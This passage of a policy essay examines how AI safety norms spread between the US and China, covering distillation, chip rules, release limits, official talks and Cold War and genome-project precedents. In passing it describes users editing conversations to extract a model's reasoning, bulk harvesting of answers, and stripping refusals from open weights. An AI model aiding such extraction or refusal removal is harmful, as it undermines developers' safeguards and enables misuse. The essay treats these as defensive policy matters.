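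Thomson Reuters, the Canadian company that owns Reuters, told the news agency that it had "substantially retrained" Qwen to fit its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality. The company used a Chinese model but rejected its developer's defaults, so a ban would have prevented very little transfer of norms in this case.

A disclosure rule would mostly affect the last step, keeping a norm when it becomes a burden. A company used to a Qwen model and its safety filter might drop both to avoid bad publicity. But the rule would also give researchers their first systematic record of which American companies build on Chinese weights. The House Homeland Security Committee complained that this was hard to track.

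### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often do it with their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies doing it on a large scale with American models whose owners forbid it.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China in April 2026 of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July. On 8 September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026).

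Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view is more plausible, because Chinese laboratories have published methods, including R1's, that others could repeat.

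American companies have mainly responded with technical defences. Zhou describes several that Anthropic introduced in October. One, "preserved thinking", stops users from changing earlier parts of a conversation, which people had done to extract the model's reasoning. Another stops older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. A detection system looks for accounts that collect answers in bulk, with a false alarm rate below 0.1 percent. Anthropic cuts the quotas of suspicious accounts, bans them or charges them for requests that return nothing useful.

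Anthropic reported that outsiders could extract 90 to 99 percent less reasoning text after these steps, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It acknowledged losing revenue and disrupting some legitimate users. It also asked other American companies to do the same, since distillers would otherwise move to whichever service had the weakest defences. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, suggested that such defences could make it less urgent for the government to act on open models.

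The defences against distillation may also stop safety behaviour from spreading unintentionally. Just as a Qwen model learned political limits from a few of R1's answers, a Chinese model trained on Claude's answers could pick up some of Claude's refusals, if the copied answers included any. That would be a poor way to spread a norm, since distillers mostly want answers about coding and mathematics, and a developer can remove any refusals it doesn't like. But it is one of the few ways a Chinese model could acquire the behaviour of a closed American model.

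A rule against editing conversations may also hinder safety research, because some tests involve editing a conversation to see how a model reacts. Outside researchers in either country would find those tests harder to run.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for years, but Chinese laboratories could legally rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department moved to limit this on 16 November 2026, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Its new rule took effect three days later. Data centres now need an American licence for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026) by the law firm Morrison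 Foerster.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). But the rule sets up a licensing system, so the actual delay will depend on how many licences the department grants and whether Chinese chips improve. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because China is trying to build its own.

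When Chinese developers release models less often, outsiders have fewer chances to see how they handle safety. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute could study Kimi K3 because Moonshot published it. But a shortage of chips also encourages Chinese laboratories to release weights. Webster observes that the laboratories struggle to serve users while training their next models, and that open weights let others supply the computers to run the models. The rule may therefore lead to fewer Chinese models without making the remaining ones less open.

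### American models and methods behind closed doors

American laboratories keep most of their best models closed for commercial reasons, and the government has added its own restrictions. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. In early July, Mythos, a cybersecurity model, was still available only to some trusted American organisations.

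The government's reason was that Chinese, Russian or other military intelligence services might misuse the models. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official disputed part of this, telling CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts appear in ChinaTechNews.com's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

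These limits hinder the spread of safety norms less than one might expect, because Chinese researchers have learned more from American documents than from American models. The Shanghai laboratory, for example, could borrow from American companies' published safety policies without using Mythos.

Secret testing rules are a bigger obstacle. On 4 August the White House showed American companies its framework for testing advanced models before release, but it doesn't intend to publish the framework, according to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). A Chinese laboratory that wanted to run the same tests would have no published rules to follow, and neither would an American start-up that hadn't been shown the framework.

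The framework also leaves out American open-weights models. Only closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities are candidates for testing, and their makers submit them voluntarily, though open models could come under review later if they become much more capable. Chinese developers can download and build on American open models but not closed ones, so the government's main testing programme currently skips the models most likely to spread an American testing standard abroad. In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, Stan (2026) found in August that the White House's list of 15 critical technologies also omits open-weights AI.

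American companies still publish some open models, such as Reflection AI's Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model released in October. Chinese developers can therefore examine some recent American weights, although the companies mostly keep their strongest work private.

### Chinese limits on releases

Chinese officials have considered restrictions too. In June and early July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Two people told Reuters the discussions covered open as well as closed models. One of them said officials also talked about treating leaks or theft of private AI technology as national security crimes, and about restricting who may fund AI start-ups. The limits might apply only to future models, and Reuters couldn't establish when or whether they would take effect.

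Chinese legal experts discussed a possible design for restrictions in May, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to register them. More advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China.

The officials mainly wanted to keep home-grown AI under Chinese control. They also feared that the United States might use Mythos to find holes in Chinese software. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, has argued that China needs its own Mythos. If each government holds back its best hacking models because the other does, researchers on both sides will have fewer dangerous models to examine together, although criminals will also have fewer to download.

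In a speech at a Shanghai AI conference on 17 July, Xi Jinping encouraged "open source and openness". Webster disagrees with some observers who thought this settled the question. He points out that Xi turned next to security and control, and that the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 plan, before today's language models existed. Safety and security are usually the same word in Mandarin, so "security" in such a speech could include the dangers that Western safety researchers worry about. Xi also called for better ways to prevent a loss of control over AI.

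Webster doesn't expect fear of dissidents to cause a crackdown, because the authorities already monitor the Chinese internet closely and the strongest models need very expensive computers. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could cause one. Beijing also has good reasons to want the releases to continue, because they bring prestige, attract investment and customers for Chinese cloud services, and undercut the expensive American models.

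Policy analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned in July that the rules might soon change, as models such as GLM-5.2 approached the best American ones. So far the releases have continued. Moonshot published Kimi K3 after the ministry's meetings became public, and Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August.

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August is harder to interpret because pressure from Beijing would explain it as well as a borrowed American norm does. The company had attended the ministry's meetings, and the staging looks like the middle tier of the legal experts' proposal. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

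A formal Chinese limit on releasing model weights would harm this route more than any American measure now in force. An American ban on using Chinese models would leave their weights on Hugging Face, where researchers could still test them. If Beijing stopped publication, CAISI and other foreign researchers would have no new weights to test, and American developers, who build a large share of their open models on Chinese ones, would lose that source.

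### Chinese limits on people

Chinese restrictions on travel began informally. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The reported reason was that travellers might reveal confidential information abroad. The Straits Times reported in 2026 that China had since extended travel curbs to top AI specialists at private companies.

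Business links are under pressure as well. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. The authorities also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export rules. New rules in June tightened control over foreign deals involving Chinese technology or data.

Travel curbs, like visa refusals, deprive researchers of the informal conversations that hubs can't replace. Senior scientists may still get permission to attend official dialogues, so the engineers who run the tests are probably affected most.

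### Official talks after the 2026 summits

The US and Chinese governments agreed in 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. 水母网's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a text from Chinese state television, describes these events. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed in principle to resume the talks.

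At their September meeting in Washington, they went further and set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was due to meet by November.

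A near miss at sea may have sped up the talks. CNN reported in September that an American military analyst had used a chatbot that wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo in the Middle East as nuclear components for Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) notes that negotiators met in New York two days after the report and published the agreement six days after that. Neither government has connected the events, and the incident cannot have started the talks, because the leaders had already agreed in May to hold them.

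Bessent said that the warning channel should let either side send prompt alerts about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* notes that nobody has publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. 虎嗅网 adds that the governments haven't settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough for an alert. China doesn't want the United States to decide alone.

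Open models make these questions harder. If someone in a third country downloads Qwen, removes its refusals and uses it to attack a hospital, Alibaba may not know. It isn't obvious which government should send the alert, and neither could withdraw the weights.

Before the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent also expected the countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the most direct official attempt so far to share a testing standard. But the American framework, which leaves out open models, is secret, so American officials would first have to decide how much of it to show.

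After the meeting, Bessent emphasised a different result, that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. In AsiaOne's account, he announced no agreement on open models or testing methods. He said keeping the lead was the best American defence against dangerous Chinese models, which leaves little room for shared rules on publishing weights. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

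The talks avoid some of the biggest disputes. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September that chip controls were not on the agenda, and China joined the dialogue even though American agencies had accused its companies of distillation two weeks earlier. Keeping these disputes out of the talks probably made an agreement possible. It also lets the governments discuss how to test models while making it harder for each other's researchers to obtain them.

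Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If the two governments exchange testing methods, a Chinese company that later adopts an American test may have learned of it from its own government instead of from a model hub.

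## Earlier scientific cooperation between rival states

Scientists in rival countries shared sensitive knowledge long before model hubs existed. During the Cold War, American and Soviet seismologists helped design a system for detecting secret nuclear tests, and American officials described to the Soviet Union how they locked their nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, a group of laboratories, eventually from six countries, agreed to publish human DNA sequences almost as fast as they produced them. The First World War, by contrast, led Allied scientists to shut out their German and Austrian colleagues, and economists have since estimated how this affected research.

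Only the weapon locks were a safety device. The seismic system let governments check whether a rival was keeping its promises, and the DNA rule governed publishing. But people in several countries adopted both the seismic system and the DNA rule, and the records show who pushed them to do so.

### Detecting secret nuclear tests

A nuclear explosion deep underground releases no radioactive cloud, so the main evidence of it is a small earthquake. This made a ban on nuclear tests hard to negotiate, because a government could test in secret and blame a natural tremor. Official statements about the evidence were not always reliable either. After the first fully contained underground test, in Nevada in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no more than 400 km away. The commission raised the figure to 3,700 km after scientists protested, as the Italian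 seismologist Rodolfo Console recounts in *The GSE Story* (2025).

Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in July 1958 to study how to monitor a nuclear test ban. The British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 land stations, which was never built. It would have correctly identified 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to investigate the rest. Soviet experts expected about 20 such cases a year and American experts about 100. The difference mattered because the Soviet government disliked foreign inspections.

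Experts kept meeting until 1973 but made little progress. Two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a system and that scientists needed a permanent group with a political mandate. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts. Soviet experts missed its first session but joined within about a year, and by 1986 a Chinese expert was attending.

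The group designed a system for exchanging two levels of data. Level I was a short summary of each signal, including its arrival time and strength. Level II was the full recording, which a country would send on request when an event looked suspicious. In the early trials, analysts read the numbers off the recordings by eye and sent them by telex over the network that weather services used.

Such brief summaries were useful because the arrival times of seismic waves are enough to estimate how far away an event was. The fastest waves from a distant event travel through the ground at about 8 km a second and a slower group at about 3.5, so at 1,000 km they arrive after about 125 and 286 seconds. A gap of about 160 seconds therefore means that the source is about 1,000 km away. Several stations can combine their distances to find the location. Around 1980, the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR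 found that a cluster of six instruments, all within 2 km of each other, could locate an event by itself. Its estimates typically differed by 30 km from those of the whole Nordic network.

The group held three large trials, mostly using natural earthquakes:

| Trial | What countries exchanged | Where analysts combined it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Level I summaries, mainly over the weather network | Experimental centres |
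| 1991 | Summaries and full recordings, over faster links | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995 to 2000 | Continuous data, later including sound and radioactivity | One prototype centre in Arlington |

The Conference on Disarmament reported that the 1984 trial provided practical experience that nobody had before. More than 50 countries took part in the last trial, and its bulletins listed 99,212 events. Negotiators wrote the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty during that trial and adopted the treaty in 1996. The prototype's software then went to the treaty organisation in Vienna. NORSAR (1996) credited the group with making seismic monitoring the most advanced of the treaty's four detection methods.

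The work took twenty years. The United States funded Norway's large seismic array, NORSAR, contributing 8.3 million kroner in the two years from July 1970, compared with 0.22 million from Norway's research council. Its reason was military, because the array could detect Soviet tests. NORSAR nevertheless invited Soviet scientists. Ivan Passechnik, who presented Soviet research at its 1971 seminar, later spent ten years as the main Soviet spokesman in the Geneva group.

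When the Cold War ended, researchers compared the array's recordings with American and Soviet lists of tests and found that the array had detected every test, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had 187 signatories in September 2025 but was still not in force (CTBTO (2025)). The United States and China have signed it but not ratified it. Its monitoring system runs provisionally, so countries have kept sharing seismic data for almost thirty years without a treaty in force. Brazil and Norway have proposed a new expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament, inspired by the earlier Geneva group, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*.

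### Telling the Soviet Union about weapon locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a soldier or thief without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. Around 1960, American officials worried about the warheads they kept at allied bases in Europe, often with only a few American guards. President Kennedy ordered locks for them in June 1962.

The United States then shared the idea with the Soviet Union. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the locks in a public speech in December 1962, and American scientists talked about them with Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States gained if the Soviet Union locked its weapons too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* adds that early locks were simple enough to explain without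 revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

Sharing covered only the general idea. Later locks were built deep inside the weapon and could disable it after several wrong codes, so explaining one in detail would have revealed part of the weapon's design and perhaps a way around the lock.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks why countries sometimes withhold nuclear safety technology from a rival even when sharing it would make both safer. He argues that the type of technology matters as well as the politics. A country can share a simple device by describing it in general terms, but a complex one requires engineers from both sides to work together closely, because much of the knowledge is practical and unwritten. Governments allow that only when their scientists have already built up trust.

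Ding's cases include American help to the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. After the Soviet collapse, American and Russian weapons laboratories cooperated widely on the security of nuclear material. Washington refused to share the locks with China in the 1990s. Four countries are too few to isolate the effect of trust, since they also differed in other ways. Russia in the 1990s, for example, was much weaker and friendlier than China is now. But the theory explains why Washington would tell an enemy about one lock and refuse to discuss another, which a simple account of national interest does not.

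The effect of the American disclosures is less clear. The Soviet Union put locks on its weapons, but the Communist Party had its own reasons to fear that officers might use the weapons without permission, and Soviet engineers could have invented locks themselves. The case is good evidence that rivals share safety ideas, but weaker evidence that the sharing made the difference. The United States lost very little by sharing, because a general description gave the Soviet Union no military advantage.

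Cooperation with China on other nuclear subjects began after the political opening of the early 1970s. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China was a latecomer and eager to learn. The two countries' weapons laboratories began a small exchange programme in 1994, but it broke down within about five years as American politicians accused China of stealing warhead designs.

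In 2016 the United States and China opened a joint centre near Beijing for training in nuclear security, meaning the protection of nuclear material from theft. Their rivalry has since derailed official work on the subject, according to NTI (2026), a Washington non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, though experts from both countries still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026. Nuclear theft would harm both countries and preventing it brings little military advantage, so this ought to be one of the easiest subjects for them to keep cooperating on.

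### Releasing DNA sequences every day

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, aimed to sequence all human DNA. Geneticists at the time often kept their data to themselves, and David Haussler, who worked on the project, recalls that successful researchers held on to theirs for as long as possible (UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*). From 1992 the project's American funders required laboratories to release data within six months, which gave them time to check for errors and apply for patents.

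About fifty scientists and officials met in Bermuda in February 1996 to plan the sequencing of human DNA. Two of them, John Sulston from Britain and Robert Waterston from the United States, had spent years mapping the DNA of a tiny worm, in a field where people shared results long before publishing them. They proposed doing the same with human DNA. The resulting Bermuda Principles called for laboratories to release any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 DNA letters, preferably daily, and to send finished sequences to public databases immediately.

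*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) describes several leading scientists' objections to daily data release. Maynard Olson, who had helped to invent an important mapping method, boycotted the meeting. He favoured open data but thought a laboratory needed more than a day to find out whether its machines were working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams argued in the journal *Science* that daily release might suit the largest centres but was wrong for everyone else.

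Supporters of daily release had practical reasons as well as principles. It let laboratories spot each other's mistakes and avoid sequencing the same region twice. It also blocked some patents, because an inventor can't patent something already public. A gene of unknown function became unpatentable in practice once its sequence was in a database. Companies could still patent a drug or a test based on a gene they understood. Some drug companies supported the rule because they feared having to buy dozens of licences before starting research.

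### How the funders enforced the rule

The main source of pressure to share data was money. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90 percent of the project's human sequencing. Laboratories that refused to share could lose their place in the most prestigious project in biology. The big centres "would just roll over them", one official recalled, and sequence their portion of the DNA.

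The project also had ways to punish slow laboratories without expelling them. Each laboratory had to list publicly the regions it planned to sequence, and from 1997 each could claim only about three times as much DNA as it had released the year before. At the yearly meetings everyone could compare what each laboratory had promised with what it had delivered. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the US Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called this "punishment by public humiliation".

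China joined the Human Genome Project in 1999 on condition that it followed the Bermuda Principles, which called for daily release of sequence data. A laboratory in Beijing sequenced about 1 percent of the genome, on chromosome 3. This is a clear case of a Chinese laboratory adopting a foreign practice through a shared scientific project. But the project's leaders set the condition, so the laboratory's compliance doesn't show that it would have chosen daily release by itself.

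Other countries' compliance with the Bermuda Principles was uneven. Germany, Japan and France had policies that encouraged patents or restricted the release of data, and their officials had to work around those policies. In some cases national companies saw sequences before the public did. Only the genome divisions of the National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust turned the principles into formal policy. A second Bermuda meeting in 1997 reaffirmed the principles and asked scientists and funders to implement them, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*.

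Even supporters sometimes missed the daily target, and some laboratories never tried to meet it. Maxson Jones and colleagues think the rule lasted partly because it was an aspiration that left room for exceptions. A strict rule might have driven out Germany or Japan.

The rule was tested hardest in 1998, when Venter announced a private company, later called Celera, to compete with the public project. The company planned to release data every three months and sell access to its database. The public project kept to fast release and used the contrast to defend its funding, so the norm had become useful to the people who followed it. Researchers have since had to relax daily, unrestricted release, partly because so much newer data comes from identifiable people with a right to privacy (Cook-Deegan, 2017).

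### The boycott of German and Austrian science

The First World War divided scientists along national lines. Journals from enemy countries arrived late or not at all, and international conferences ended. After the war, Allied scientists set up new international bodies that excluded Germany, Austria and their allies, and kept them out of most conferences until 1926.

The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger measured the effect in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018). They first checked whether knowledge had stopped crossing between the camps. After 1914 scientists cited recent research from abroad less often, and the titles of papers from different camps became less alike, which suggests that the camps were working on increasingly different problems.

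They then used the fact that the split hurt some scientists more than others. They defined frontier research as the top 1 percent or top 3 percent of papers by citations. Before the war, some scientists had relied on frontier papers from abroad and others on frontier papers from home. The war disrupted both groups' work, but only the first group lost access to much of the frontier research it relied on.

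In an invented example of this comparison, each group published 100 papers a year before the war. Afterwards, the group that had relied on home research publishes 80 and the group that had relied on foreign research publishes 65. Conscription, shortages and everything else that affected both groups account for 20 lost papers in each. The other 15 papers lost by the second group are the estimated effect of losing access to foreign research.

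Scientists who had depended on foreign frontier research published fewer papers in leading journals after 1914 and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents, so the harm extended to technology. Productivity fell twice as much for those who had relied on the top 1 percent of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent. In absolute terms, it fell most among the most productive scientists.

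The method can't remove every effect of the war. If armies recruited chemists with foreign ties more often than other chemists, for example, part of the loss would be due to military service. But the effect is larger for the very best papers, as we would expect if access was the cause, and conscription can't easily explain that difference.

### Did the scientists make the difference?

Political scientists call groups like the one in Geneva epistemic communities. Peter Haas defined an epistemic community in 1992 as a network of professionals with recognised expertise on a subject that matters to policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, ways of judging evidence, and preferred policies. Officials facing a technical question they don't understand turn to such a group, which can then shape their view of their country's interests.

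Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control in the same year. He traced arms control to a fairly small group of American strategists and scientists who argued around 1960 that each side was safer if the other could also survive an attack and had no reason to strike first. They persuaded officials in Washington, and their argument then reached Soviet leaders through negotiations and contacts between scientists. Adler credited it with a large part in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

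One objection is that governments adopt expert ideas only when those ideas already suit them. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both had good reasons to avoid an expensive race to build missile defences. The other cases also offer some support for this objection. The Geneva group had described the exchange of full seismic recordings in 1978, but the Soviet Union made its own proposal to exchange them only in August 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power, though the seismologists' case was no stronger than before. Germany and Japan likewise accepted daily release of DNA data in a form that left their patent policies mostly intact.

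Political change explains the timing of the test ban treaty better than its content. In 1958 politicians were interested in a ban, but the experts had no tested system to offer, and their estimates of how many inspections it would need differed by a factor of five. By 1994, when treaty negotiations began, the Geneva group had completed two large trials and was preparing a third. The end of the Cold War gave governments the will to negotiate, but they could hardly have built a working global network from nothing in two years. The experts' main contribution was probably having a system ready when negotiations began.

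AI safety researchers in the two countries only partly form such a community. They use many of the same methods, and the scientists in the unofficial dialogues have agreed on several red lines. But the researchers don't yet share a way of judging evidence, because Chinese and American tests use different definitions of harm.

### How AI platforms compare

| Condition | Seismic data | Weapon locks | DNA sequences | AI platforms |
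|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government backing | Formal mandate from 1976 | American officials chose to share | Public agencies and a charity paid | No mandate for the platforms |
| Power to enforce | None, countries volunteered | None | Funders could exclude a laboratory | Hubs could set conditions but set few |
| Outsiders can check | Yes, with their own instruments | No | Yes, in public databases | Open weights yes, developers' practices mostly no |
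| Military value | High, but the shared data revealed little about weapons | High, but the general idea revealed little | Low | High for some abilities, such as hacking |

Open weights resemble seismic data in that anyone can examine them without the developer's help, but the examination proves less. An earthquake wave's arrival time doesn't depend on the observer's opinion of the country it came from, while a model's refusal rate depends on who wrote the prompts and what they count as harm. Seismometers also detected events that governments wanted to hide, but no instrument can detect that a laboratory skipped its safety tests or trained a dangerous model that it never published. A Geneva group for AI would therefore have to first agree on what to measure, then exchange results on a few models that everyone can download. Inspect, the British testing toolkit that the Shanghai AI Laboratory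 already uses, would be a reasonable place to start.

The genome project is the most appealing model for a hub, but Hugging Face has far less power than the project's funders had. It could refuse to list a model without safety results, much as the funders refused partners who would not share data. But it doesn't pay Alibaba or Moonshot, and both could publish on ModelScope instead. The genome laboratories were also dividing up one job, so each gained when the others shared. AI companies compete with one another, so they are more like Celera, which did not follow the Bermuda Principles, than the public laboratories.

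American and Chinese science agencies could still copy part of the approach by requiring anyone who trains a model with their grants to publish its safety tests. This requirement would cover universities and institutes such as the Shanghai laboratory, but not the companies that release the strongest models.

Ding's account of the weapon locks is the most useful for deciding what to share. The safetensors file format resembles an early lock, because an engineer can explain it in a page and it reveals nothing about how a laboratory trains its models. The best techniques for drawing out a model's full hacking ability resemble a later lock, because explaining them would help a rival. Unofficial contact is probably enough to spread simple measures, but complex ones need a level of trust that the two countries struggled to maintain even on nuclear security.

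The analogy with warhead locks breaks down because governments don't control AI the way they controlled warheads. In the 1960s, the US and Soviet governments owned nearly all of them, and either could order its engineers to fit locks. Private companies build the leading AI models, and a president can't have a lock added to published weights that thousands of people have already copied.

The boycott of German and Austrian science differs from the present restrictions in one important way. Journals stopped crossing borders in 1914, while a student in Beijing can still read an American preprint on the day it appears. The current restrictions mostly affect people, computer chips and products. The study also measured scientific output, which gives little evidence of whether separation makes researchers more careless.

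The finding about the top 1 percent of papers may still apply, though the cause is now secrecy at the leading American laboratories rather than a boycott. That secrecy has cut off Chinese researchers, and most American researchers, from part of the frontier. If those laboratories also keep their best safety methods private, open conferences and hubs will spread only the methods that companies are willing to share.
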